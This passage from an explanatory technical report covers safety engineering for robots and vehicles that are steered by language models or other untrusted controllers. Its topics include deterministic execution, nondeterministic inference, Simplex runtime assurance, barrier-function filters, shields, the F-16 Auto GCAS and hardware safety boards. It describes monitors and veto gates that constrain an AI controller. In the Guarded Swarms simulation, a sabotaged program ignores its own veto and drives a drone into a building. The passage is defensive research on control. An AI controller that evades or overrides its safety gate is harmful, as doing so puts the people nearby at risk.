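When the driver's behaviour, the model's outputs and the model's response times were the same, the system always behaved the same way, even missing the same deadlines. Response times matter because a late output triggers the deadline handler. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model produces the same warning after 240 ms on one run and 260 ms on another, and the deadline falls between the two. The driver hears the warning on the first run, but the fallback takes over on the second. Lohstroh (2021), in slides on Lingua Franca, calls a program deterministic only if it misses no deadlines, because a miss depends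 on factors outside the language. Prahlad and colleagues count the response time as an input, so their system can miss deadlines and still be deterministic.

Both larger models missed deadlines in the speed-change scenario, and there were more misses in the lane change, where the coach also had to monitor the driver's head position. Prahlad and colleagues describe the misses as relatively rare and attribute them to the overhead of the rest of the program, the frequent requests, and slower responses when the car's motion and the driver's behaviour were changing quickly. All three deadlines are longer than the 100 ms between requests, so a new request can come due before the model has finished the last one.

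Some misses would be likely even without these problems, because the slowest of 300 measurements is not an upper bound. If conditions in the car exactly matched those in the timing tests, the next response would have a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300. At ten requests a second, that averages about two misses a minute. To prove a bound, an engineer would have to analyse every path through the software and the worst behaviour of the hardware. Engineers can do this for small control programs on simple processors, but it is much harder for a language model on a workstation. Without a proved bound, the designer has to assume the model will sometimes be late and make sure the fallback is safe.

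Determinism also does not ensure that a model's instructions are correct. The smallest model had the shortest worst-case response time, but its instructions were wrong, and given the same inputs, the car would drive past the stop sign every time. This repeatability helps an engineer find the cause but does not protect people at the junction. The evidence that larger models coach better is limited, since Prahlad and colleagues present representative runs with a scripted driver and have yet to test the system with real drivers.

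### Why repeatable behaviour is still useful

Determinism makes tests more informative. If the order of messages can change, a test that passes today may fail tomorrow under a heavier load. Menard and colleagues cite a study of publicly discussed bugs in Akka programs, in which such races caused 14.6% of the bugs. In a deterministic program, each test has one correct result. An engineer can also replace the language model with a script that sends ACTUATE at the wrong moment, sends nonsense, or sends nothing. This tests how the rest of the system handles these mistakes without waiting for a real model to make them.

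Determinism also makes faults easier to detect. If two copies of a deterministic controller receive the same inputs and produce different outputs, at least one of them is faulty. The outputs of nondeterministic controllers might differ even when both are working correctly.

After an accident, an engineer with a log of the inputs and their timestamps can replay what happened without running the language model again. The engineer can then change one input, such as making the model's warning arrive 50 ms earlier, and see whether the car would have stopped. The replay is accurate only if the log is, so an outside investigator would also need a reason to trust the log.

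### Making existing robot software deterministic

Few robot developers are likely to rewrite their software in a new language. Many use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which passes messages between software components and runs code called a callback when a message arrives. The order of callbacks depends on processor load and network delays. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard that earlier researchers found in the driving software Autoware.Auto. A car that should stop and then reverse could process the reverse command first and try to reverse at high speed.

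In June 2026, Teper and colleagues presented a tool that reads a ROS 2 program and, without changing the original code, generates a Lingua Franca program to control the order in which the callbacks run. They first tried it on a small network in which messages travel along two paths to the same node, with a random delay of up to 10 ms on each path. The callback for the first path ran first 49% of the time under ordinary ROS 2 and every time under Lingua Franca.

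They then ran a synthetic version of the Autoware driving system, with 24 nodes, 20 times for 60 seconds each. Its planning node receives six kinds of message, which form 15 pairs. In ordinary ROS 2, for 12 of the 15 pairs, how often one message came before the other varied by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely. With Lingua Franca, the order was identical in all 20 runs.

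| Time from laser scan to control signal, after startup | Ordinary ROS 2 | With Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Average, depending on the run | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
| Longest | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |

Most of the extra time in Lingua Franca's average comes from waiting rather than computation. The laser scanner and the planner both run on 100 ms timers. Lingua Franca fires the two timers at the same logical instant, so each scan arrives just too late for the planner and waits for its next cycle. In ordinary ROS 2, the wait depends on when each node started. A designer using Lingua Franca can offset the timers, which should remove much of the wait and still give the same delay on every run.

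In the small network, a logical delay also made the timing more regular. Without one, the median time from start to finish was about 10 ms, with a standard deviation of 2.4 ms. With a total delay of 20 ms on each path, the standard deviation fell below 0.1 ms, but the node then acted on older data.

The tool only works for ROS 2 programs without multiple nodes publishing on the same topic, callbacks that block while waiting for a reply, or components that join or leave while the system is running. The last restriction would be a problem for a rescue team that loses drones. Teper and colleagues ran their tests on one computer with artificial workloads and no language model, so the tests provide little evidence of how the tool would perform over real networks or with slow, irregular inference.

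### Time-triggered systems

Industry has used a stricter form of deterministic coordination for decades. In a time-triggered system, components act on a fixed timetable rather than whenever a message arrives. *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, by Kopetz and Bauer, describes a design in which every computer shares a fault-tolerant clock of known precision, and the connections between computers specify when each message is due. If a message doesn't appear in its slot, the other computers detect the fault immediately. Aircraft engine controls and railway signalling use networks of this kind.

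A faulty computer could still ruin the timetable by transmitting constantly. In *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Pfeifer and von Henke analyse an independent component that prevents this. The guardian uses fixed information about the system to turn arbitrary failures into kinds that the network protocol can handle. For instance, if a computer transmits outside its slot, the guardian can block the message, and the other computers treat the sender as silent. The guardian works regardless of why the computer failed, so the same principle would work for a computer that runs a language model.

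The disadvantage is that the schedule is rigid. A drone that detects a person just after its slot has to wait for its next slot, and the network reserves each slot even when the drone has nothing to report. A language model with irregular response times fits this scheme badly, because its answer may not be ready when its slot comes.

### Why a language model varies even at temperature zero

All these systems take the model's output as given. Another approach is to make the model itself repeatable. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero removes the randomness from token selection, so the model always picks the most likely token. This should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

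The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes requests from several users as a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

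Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With new kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new kernels increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

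Thinking Machines Lab found that ordinary language-model inference does not depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many people had blamed for varying answers. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. Like the bank account, the server is deterministic only with respect to all of its inputs, including other people's requests.

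The variation can change a model's answers as well as its wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) also affect the output, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

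Work in 2026 made repeatable output much faster to generate. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the server switched the whole batch to slower kernels, and its output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them under fixed conditions and, if any differ, goes back to the last matching token. More than half of requests needed no correction. By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the slowdown further by fixing only the kernel choices that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang.

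Those modes also have gaps. Servers may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse earlier calculations, and either can change the order of addition. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes. With a small Gemma model, all four gave mismatches in every category of test. Qin and colleagues then built a server with a computer-checked proof of repeatability. The proof shows that scheduling and memory reuse never change the data the kernels receive for a request, and that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order. The server's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

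This proof applies to language models with billions of parameters, far larger than anything in the neural-network verification competition. It can cover such large models because it concerns the order of the arithmetic, not the meaning of the answers. Qin and colleagues point out that a server could meet their definition and still produce the wrong tokens. The proof also assumes that the compiler correctly turns the kernels into GPU code, and it applies only while the model, software and hardware stay fixed.

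Repeatable inference would solve Tuesday's problem for the rescue team if the rest of the prompt was also the same. But a real drone rarely receives the same picture twice, and a slightly different picture can still produce a different report. Even with repeatable inference, the model can take longer on one run than on another, so one of two identical reports may miss its time window.

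## How can a physical system keep an untrusted controller within safe limits?

A drone can follow every rule for coordinating with its team and still fly into a cliff on an approved mission. Runtime assurance is meant to prevent this by switching to a simple, trusted controller while that controller can still bring the drone to safety.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, and a backup controller that performs worse but that engineers can analyse fully. A decision module monitors the vehicle's state and applies a rule for switching between them. In the inspection drone, the advanced controller would be the language model and its route planner, and the backup might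 only be able to brake and hover.

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A learned model is much like an untested upgrade. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a later design, Neural Simplex, in which the advanced controller is a neural network.

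### When the backup has to take over

The monitor can't wait until the vehicle breaks a limit, because the backup needs time and space to work. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², and 0.1 seconds pass between the monitor's reading and the moment the brakes respond. For speed v, delay t and braking b, the car needs

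vt + v²/(2b) = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres.

If the monitor switches to the backup 41 metres from the obstacle, the car still hits it at about 3 m/s, even if the backup works correctly. The calculation assumes the car holds its speed during the delay. If the untrusted controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² until the brakes respond, the car needs 42.8 metres to stop.

A state is recoverable if the backup can stop the car in time from there. At each check, the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge only if the car will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever that controller does in between. Otherwise the backup takes over at once, while the car is still recoverable. So a car that starts in a recoverable state always stays recoverable, which proves that the rule works. As with a gate, the proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted part works.

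The argument does depend on the brakes. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 2 + 20²/(2 × 3), or about 69 metres. If the designers assumed a dry road, the monitor still switches at 42 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 13 m/s. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows. The designers could always assume a wet road, but the backup would then interrupt about 27 metres too early in dry weather. They could also have the car estimate the road's grip as it drives, which would make the guarantee depend on the estimate being right.

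The decision module can also return control to the untrusted controller once the vehicle is safe and stable. If the thresholds for taking over and handing back are the same, the controllers may alternate rapidly, so designers usually leave a gap between the two thresholds.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the advanced controller completely. A control barrier function allows a gentler response, in which a filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative everywhere else. The filter then requires that

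dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the vehicle can't cross.

If the controller proposes the command u₀, the filter chooses the command u that

minimises ‖u − u₀‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x).

If u₀ already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged. For many vehicles, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a small onboard computer can solve many times a second.

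For the car, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle. It measures how much room would be left if the car braked fully now. (To keep the formula short, this ignores the delay.) Since d shrinks at speed v, an acceleration of a gives dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second, the limits for a car that is still travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road are:

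| Distance to obstacle | Room left after braking, h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 50 metres, if the controller proposes to brake at 1 m/s², the filter increases this to 2.5 m/s². If the controller proposes 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. Simplex would not have intervened until the car had to brake as hard as it could.

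The difficult part is finding h. It must account for what the motors and brakes can do, or there may be no available command that satisfies the condition. Finding h is simple for a car on a straight road, but much harder for a drone in gusty wind. Researchers sometimes train a neural network to represent the function, but then someone has to verify the network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that enforcement based on unverified certificates (its term for such functions) has no guarantee of correctness.

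### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learning system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will try dangerous actions unless something prevents it. Shields guard against this by monitoring or correcting unsafe actions to enforce safety rules written in temporal logic, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes.

The designer computes the shield in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the world with finitely many states. If the rule depends on past events, software first turns it into a small state machine that remembers what matters, and adds its memory to the model. The computation then finds the states from which the system can obey the rule forever:

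1. Start with W, the set of all states that don't break the rule.
2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

In symbols, each round computes

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action in s keeps every possible next state in Wₖ}.

The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in the final set. It can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is forbidden.

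Suppose the inspection drone works up to three legs from its charging pad. Away from the pad, every action takes one unit of charge, or two in a headwind. The rule is "always, charge ≥ 0". The first round removes all states away from the pad with zero or one unit left, because the next action could take two. The second removes states with two or three units left that are two or three legs out, because the drone might reach the next stop with too little to continue. The third removes states with four or five units left that are three legs out, and the fourth removes nothing. So the drone needs at least two units for every leg between it and the pad.

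Suppose the drone is two legs out with seven units left. Flying another leg could leave it with five units when it needs six to return, so the shield blocks that action. The drone may still hover or turn back. If the model is right, the learner can find the best order for visiting the pylons without risking a flat battery. If a storm makes one leg use three units, the guarantee fails for the same reason the car's did on the wet road.

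Shields also become hard to compute as the model grows. Four variables with 100 possible values each already produce 100 million states. A shield for this rule would also allow the drone to stay on its pad forever, because the rule is a safety property and doesn't require the drone to inspect anything.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The strongest evidence from real use concerns a human pilot rather than an AI system. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has fainted in a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014.

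Auto GCAS works much like Simplex, with the pilot as the advanced controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground elevations. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot can override the autopilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes Auto GCAS as a software update, so its record is evidence for runtime assurance but not for enforcement in separate hardware.

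FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists the design priorities in order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing crashes comes last for two reasons. If the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, a pull-up could fly it into the ground, so the system switches itself off. Pilots will also disable the system, and lose its protection, if it often takes over when nothing is wrong. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) therefore advises delaying activation as long as possible while still avoiding enough collisions.

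A more powerful backup can wait longer before taking over. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses roughly 140 metres of height in a 5g pull-up, ignoring the time it takes to roll upright, but about 550 metres at 2g. With the weaker pull-up, the system would have to interrupt many low passes that the pilot intended.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals as a minimum when announcing that Israel would install the system. These totals may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin's page gives them alongside plans for 2020. The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install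 Auto GCAS*.

Calling each of these events a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to doubt in some cases, such as two that Popular Science describes, in which pilots lost consciousness over a Nevada training range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it.

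The FAA VAIL Project also reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no crashes of this type in more than eight years. But such figures cover only aircraft that were working properly, and a backup can't help if the fault that makes it necessary also disables it. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, while in cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the main horizon display kept showing false information without a warning, and the pilot became disoriented. The aircraft reported an Auto GCAS failure at the moment of the power loss, which also disabled a recovery system that the pilot could have activated by hand. The pilot ejected with minor injuries, and the aircraft was destroyed.

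In light aircraft, it can be difficult to prevent collisions without interfering with safe flight. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the system that NASA had designed and tuned for these aircraft. It prevented 98.5% of collisions in simulations of more than 60,000 conditions. But when they replayed recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, the system would have taken over unnecessarily in over 30% of them, especially near airports. Some of these false alarms occurred during practice landings in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again. At least one came from an error in the recorded altitude rather than from the system.

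LeClair and colleagues had better results with NASA software in a real light aircraft, with few unnecessary activations in 53 flights totalling 61 hours. The software also avoided the ground when they recreated past accidents. But they found critical deficiencies in it, and 53 flights are too few to estimate how often rare failures would happen.

No neural controller seems to have a service record like this yet. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that AI had used infrared sensor data to fly a modified F-16 into intercept positions against another jet. This is a demanding test of an AI pilot, but a successful intercept is little evidence about a safety layer. To judge the layer, engineers would need to know how often it took over, how often it was right to do so, and whether it ever took over too late.

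### The Guarded Swarms boards

The drones in Guarded Swarms, the earlier design by Borghoff and colleagues, have a simpler form of protection that doesn't rely on software. Each vehicle carries an analogue safety board between its flight or drive controller and its motors. Borghoff and colleagues list several channels that work in parallel:

- A thrust channel limits the power sent to the motors and how fast it can rise.
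- A tilt channel limits or cuts power if the vehicle leans or turns too far.
- A proximity channel reduces or freezes thrust near obstacles.
- A power channel shuts the motors down if the current or temperature is too high.
- A radio channel makes the vehicle land or shut down if a continuous signal disappears or a kill code arrives.
- An emergency stop lets a person cut the power with a switch.

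Any one channel can intervene without the others. If none does, the command reaches the motors unchanged. Many of the channels use comparators, circuits that switch their output when a voltage crosses a fixed level. Comparators run no program, so an attacker who controls the drone's software can't rewrite their limits. According to *Guarded Swarms*, from January 2026, each channel can veto an unsafe command within microseconds. This claim is based on the design, and the paper leaves empirical validation to future work.

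The first running version followed in November, in simulation. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, used real autopilot code with simulated vehicles, and replaced each analogue board with a program that modelled some of its channels. In one experiment, a sabotaged control program flew a drone towards a building at 5 m/s. The virtual board detected the danger in every run, but the result depended on which component enforced the veto:

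| | Sabotaged program enforces the veto | Separate gate enforces the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unsafe commands that reached the autopilot, average per run | 18.1 | 0 |
| Outcome | Hit the building at 4.94 m/s | Stopped 5.88 m away on average |

A veto works only if the component it restrains cannot ignore it. Anderson's rule that a reference monitor must always be invoked requires this, and the researchers discovered only through these attacks that their first version broke the rule. Zero collisions in ten runs is statistically compatible with a collision rate of up to 28%, so the experiment is better evidence about where to put the gate than about how reliable it is.

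The same experiment shows that even a fast veto must come early enough for the drone to brake. By default, the board was set to intervene 1.5 metres from an obstacle, but at 5 m/s the drone travelled about 4 metres before it stopped. Borghoff and colleagues therefore made the drones' boards intervene at 10 metres and release control at 12. The veto took effect within about 95 milliseconds, during which the drone covered less than half a metre. An analogue circuit would eliminate nearly all of that delay, but it would not shorten the braking distance, which makes up most of the total.

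The virtual board rejects sensor readings that are too old, so an attack on its clock caused two opposite failures. When the clock was stuck at zero, the board couldn't calculate the readings' age, so it blocked every command and kept a working drone on the ground. When the clock froze at a plausible time, the board kept accepting old readings from sensors that had stopped working. Borghoff and colleagues suggest an independent timer, which the analogue channels don't need because they work without a clock.

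A board can also miss what its sensors don't cover. In an early version, a software fault sent two drones to the same place, and they collided. Each had only a forward-facing distance sensor, but they approached each other from above, below and the side. The simulation couldn't test whether the board would survive an attack on the whole computer, because the virtual boards ran on the same machine as the software they restrained.

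### How factories do it

Factories have used separate safety equipment for decades. A safety controller is a small computer that reads door switches, light beams and stop buttons, independently of the program that runs the machine. It often has two processors that compare results and stop the machine if the results differ. The machine usually needs a continuous signal to run, so a cut cable also stops it. The radio channel in Guarded Swarms uses the same principle.

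A safety controller can apply more complicated rules than an analogue board, such as allowing a robot arm to move slowly while a door is open. But it runs software, and two processors running the same program share its bugs. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern of this kind was faults common to every identical copy. The established defence is to build the copies differently. An analogue board and a drone's flight software are so different that they are unlikely to share a design fault, but if they share a battery, its failure can still disable both, as the F-16 accident shows.

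To limit false alarms, industrial plants often install three sensors for the same hazard and shut down only when at least two detect it, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Guarded Swarms instead lets any one channel stop a drone, which protects better against a missed danger but interrupts more flights. If each of six channels needlessly stopped a drone on 1% of flights, about 6% of flights would have a false stop.

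An emergency stop button depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button, so it can only supplement automatic protection. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut power immediately or to brake the machine under power and cut power once it is still. Braking a heavy spinning blade can be safer than letting it coast.

### When stopping is not safe

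The problem is worse for anything that flies. A drone that loses thrust 30 metres up hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at 24 m/s. A board that cuts power to overheating motors to protect them may therefore injure someone below.

One way is to choose a backup action that suits the vehicle. The F-16 climbs because it can't stop in the air. Slower aircraft can't climb as well but can turn tightly, so the backups described for them in the FAA VAIL Project use either a straight climb or a climbing turn to the left or right. The drones in the November simulation held their position.

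Hovering requires something to keep adjusting the motors, and in the simulation the autopilot did this. Borghoff and colleagues want the real board to sit after the flight controller, so that it still works if an attacker takes over that controller. From there, a simple circuit can limit or cut the power, but it can't keep the drone hovering. Moving the veto closer to the motors makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with fewer safe actions. A second, very basic flight controller on the trusted side could level the drone and land it, but engineers would then have to verify that controller and its sensors too.

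A designer can also keep the vehicle out of situations that have no safe exit. The shield does this when it makes the drone turn back with seven units of charge, long before the battery is flat. Similarly, the designer can permit only routes from which the drone can always reach a landing site. This restricts where the drone can fly, and it may have to refuse a mission when someone urgently needs help. The protection also depends on which failures the designer has listed. A route that is safe if the battery runs low may not be safe if a motor breaks.

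Even a good backup action may be safe only for a while. A hovering drone eventually runs out of charge, and another aircraft may be flying towards it. Vehicles that each take their own safe action can also endanger one another. After the two simulated drones collided, the tilt channel intervened, but its response was to hold position, which a drone that has flipped over can't do.

Some failures leave no safe action. If a drone's motor might break above a crowd, the designer must decide in advance which action would be least bad, such as steering towards an empty patch of ground or opening a parachute. A proof can establish that the drone will follow that decision, but not what the decision should be.

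## How is a formal specification turned into a hardware monitor?

An analogue safety board cuts a drone's thrust when a voltage crosses a fixed level, but many rules can't be checked by comparison alone. Checking that a drone's average speed over the last ten seconds stays below 12 metres per second takes memory, arithmetic and a clock. An engineer could design a circuit by hand, but would then have to show that it follows the rule. The engineer could instead write the rule as equations in RTLola, a specification language developed in Saarbrücken, and a compiler would generate the circuit.

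### Writing the rules for a drone

RTLola treats data as streams, which are sequences of values that arrive over time. Input streams carry sensor readings, output streams carry values that the monitor computes from them, and triggers raise an alarm when a condition is true. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain the current syntax. In that syntax, the rules for a drone that must stay inside a rectangle of 400 by 200 metres could be:

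```
input x: Float
input y: Float
input speed: Float

output outside := x < 0.0 || x > 400.0 || y < 0.0 || y > 200.0
output avg_speed @1Hz := speed.aggregate(over: 10s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)

trigger outside "Outside the geofence"
trigger avg_speed > 12.0 "Too fast over the last ten seconds"
trigger @1Hz speed.aggregate(over: 1s, using: count) < 5 "Speed sensor failing"
```

The three input lines declare the drone's position, in metres from one corner of the rectangle, and its speed in metres per second. "Float" means a number that can have a fractional part.

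The stream *outside* is true if the drone is beyond any of the four sides (the symbol || means "or"). The line gives no rate, so the monitor computes the stream whenever new values of x and y arrive together. If the navigation system sent them at different moments, the monitor would never evaluate the rule, and the drone could leave without an alarm. To prevent this, the engineer would use an operator called *hold*, which takes the most recent value of each coordinate.

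The stream *avg_speed* has the rate @1Hz, so the monitor computes it once a second. It averages the readings from the last ten seconds and uses 0.0 if there are none.

The first two triggers raise the alarms for position and speed. The third counts the speed readings in the last second and raises an alarm if there are fewer than five. Without it, a failed sensor would eventually result in an average speed of 0.0, the same as a parked drone. This check has to run on the monitor's own clock, because a rule that runs only when a reading arrives can't detect that readings have stopped.

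Before generating a monitor, the compiler analyses how the streams depend on one another. It rejects two streams that each depend on the other's current value, but a stream may use its own past values, for example to keep a running total. The compiler also checks timing. It would reject the *avg_speed* line if it used the current speed directly, because there might be no reading when the clock ticks. *Pacing Types* (Kohn, Correnson and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of check works for a core part of the language that handles readings arriving at irregular times. If a specification passes, every value will exist when the monitor uses it.

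### Why the memory is bounded

A chip has a fixed number of registers, but its designers may not know in advance how many speed readings will arrive in ten seconds. At 100 readings a second, storing them all would take 1,000 registers, and a faster sensor would need more.

The monitor avoids this by keeping one partial result for each second. It consists of a sum s and a count n, which both start at zero. When a reading v arrives, the monitor replaces (s, n) with (s + v, n + 1). Once a second it computes

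average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₀),

then discards the oldest pair and starts a new one. Readings of 10, 11 and 12 in the same second leave the pair (33, 3), and a thousand readings would also leave just two numbers. The answer is exact, because the ten-second window always begins and ends on the boundary between two pairs.

The number of partial results is the window length multiplied by the update rate. Here that is 10 seconds × 1 per second = 10, and updating the average ten times a second would require 100 partial results. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) uses this method for sums, counts, averages, minimums, maximums and integrals. It wouldn't work for a median, because the medians of ten separate seconds don't determine the median of all the readings.

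The registers also have finite width. If a 32-bit register stores a sum of speeds in centimetres per second, and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the sum overflows if the sensor takes more than about a million readings in one second. No ordinary speed sensor is that fast, but an engineer has to check such limits for every sum.

### From equations to a circuit

The compiler translates the specification into VHDL, a language for describing registers and the logic between them. The circuit has two parts, with a queue between them. The first part receives readings and tracks when each once-a-second calculation is due. The second computes the streams in order of dependence, so *outside* comes after the position and before its trigger. Streams that don't depend on each other have their own circuits and run at the same time. The circuit adds the ten partial sums in pairs, which takes four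 rounds of addition instead of nine additions in a row.

Synthesis software then maps the VHDL onto the FPGA's look-up tables, which perform the logic, and its flip-flops, which each store one bit. The software also reports whether the design fits on the chip and whether signals settle in time, and estimates the chip's power use.

In 2019, Baumeister and colleagues compiled a drone specification much like the one above for a small FPGA board. The monitor took 4.28 microseconds per event on average and used 1.62 watts while working. They also tested a specification with 512 independent conditions. The parallel circuit responded within 3.77 microseconds, whereas a version that had to evaluate the conditions in sequence took 43.83. (The prototype could not handle fractions, so an engineer would have had to give speeds in whole centimetres per second.)

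A monitor with bounded memory can still lose readings. The queue absorbs short bursts, but if readings keep arriving faster than the second part can process them, the monitor loses some. When the researchers sent data to the sequential version at the highest rate, it lost 89% of the events. The engineer therefore also needs a limit on how fast data can arrive.

### The ARTIS helicopter

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) uses its ARTIS family of unmanned aircraft for research on autonomous flight. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2017) first added a software monitor, written in RTLola's predecessor Lola, and ran it on the flight computer on a test rig. Nothing in the hardware separated the monitor from the flight-control software, so they had to make sure it could not use too much memory.

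For the superARTIS helicopter, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, moved the monitor to an FPGA on a Xilinx ZC702 board. They compiled three sets of rules. The first checked whether the helicopter crossed any side of a 12-sided geofence. The second checked whether sensor readings were plausible, for example whether enough GPS satellites were in range. The third compared GPS readings with those from the accelerometers. The synthesis software estimated the power each would need:

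| Rules | Idle | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | 0.149 W | 1.871 W |
| Sensor validation | 0.156 W | 2.085 W |
| Comparison of sensors | 0.150 W | 1.911 W |

Each monitor needed less than 600 bytes of memory but used roughly half to three-quarters of the board's look-up tables. All three together would probably not have fitted on one board.

The researchers tested the monitors by replaying recorded flights through the same kind of computer the helicopter carries. The geofence monitor detected all 12 crossings in one mission. In another recording, people had pushed an aircraft around an enclosed yard, where reflected signals caused GPS speed errors of up to 1.5 metres per second. The monitors raised 113 alarms about the GPS readings and 36 about disagreements between sensors. Many of these had the same cause, such as too few satellites, so a system that responds to alarms would have to avoid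 treating each one as a new fault. A flight test was scheduled in 2020, but nobody seems to have published its results.

### What non-interference means

Baumeister and colleagues state that the monitor does not interfere with the helicopter's normal operation. It runs on its own chip, so it can't take processor time or memory from the flight controller. It gets its data from the flight logger, which already collected the position readings and had spare capacity, so the controller sends no extra messages. Engineers also know the monitor's power needs before take-off and can check that the supply is sufficient.

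This guarantee covers only the monitor's use of resources. In the replays, the monitor had no influence on the flight. If an alarm made the helicopter land or switch to a backup controller, a false alarm would interfere with the mission no matter how well the engineers had separated the chips.

Another weakness was that the monitor could report the result of a once-a-second check only when the next message from the logger arrived. This normally caused only a short delay, but if the logger froze, the monitor could detect that messages had stopped and still be unable to report it. A separate alarm wire would solve this.

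### What the group has done since 2020

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the most substantial flight work, a set of test flights with the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter. They used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms. The monitor ran in the ground control station and reported to the remote pilot, so the flights are evidence for the specification language but not for an onboard chip.

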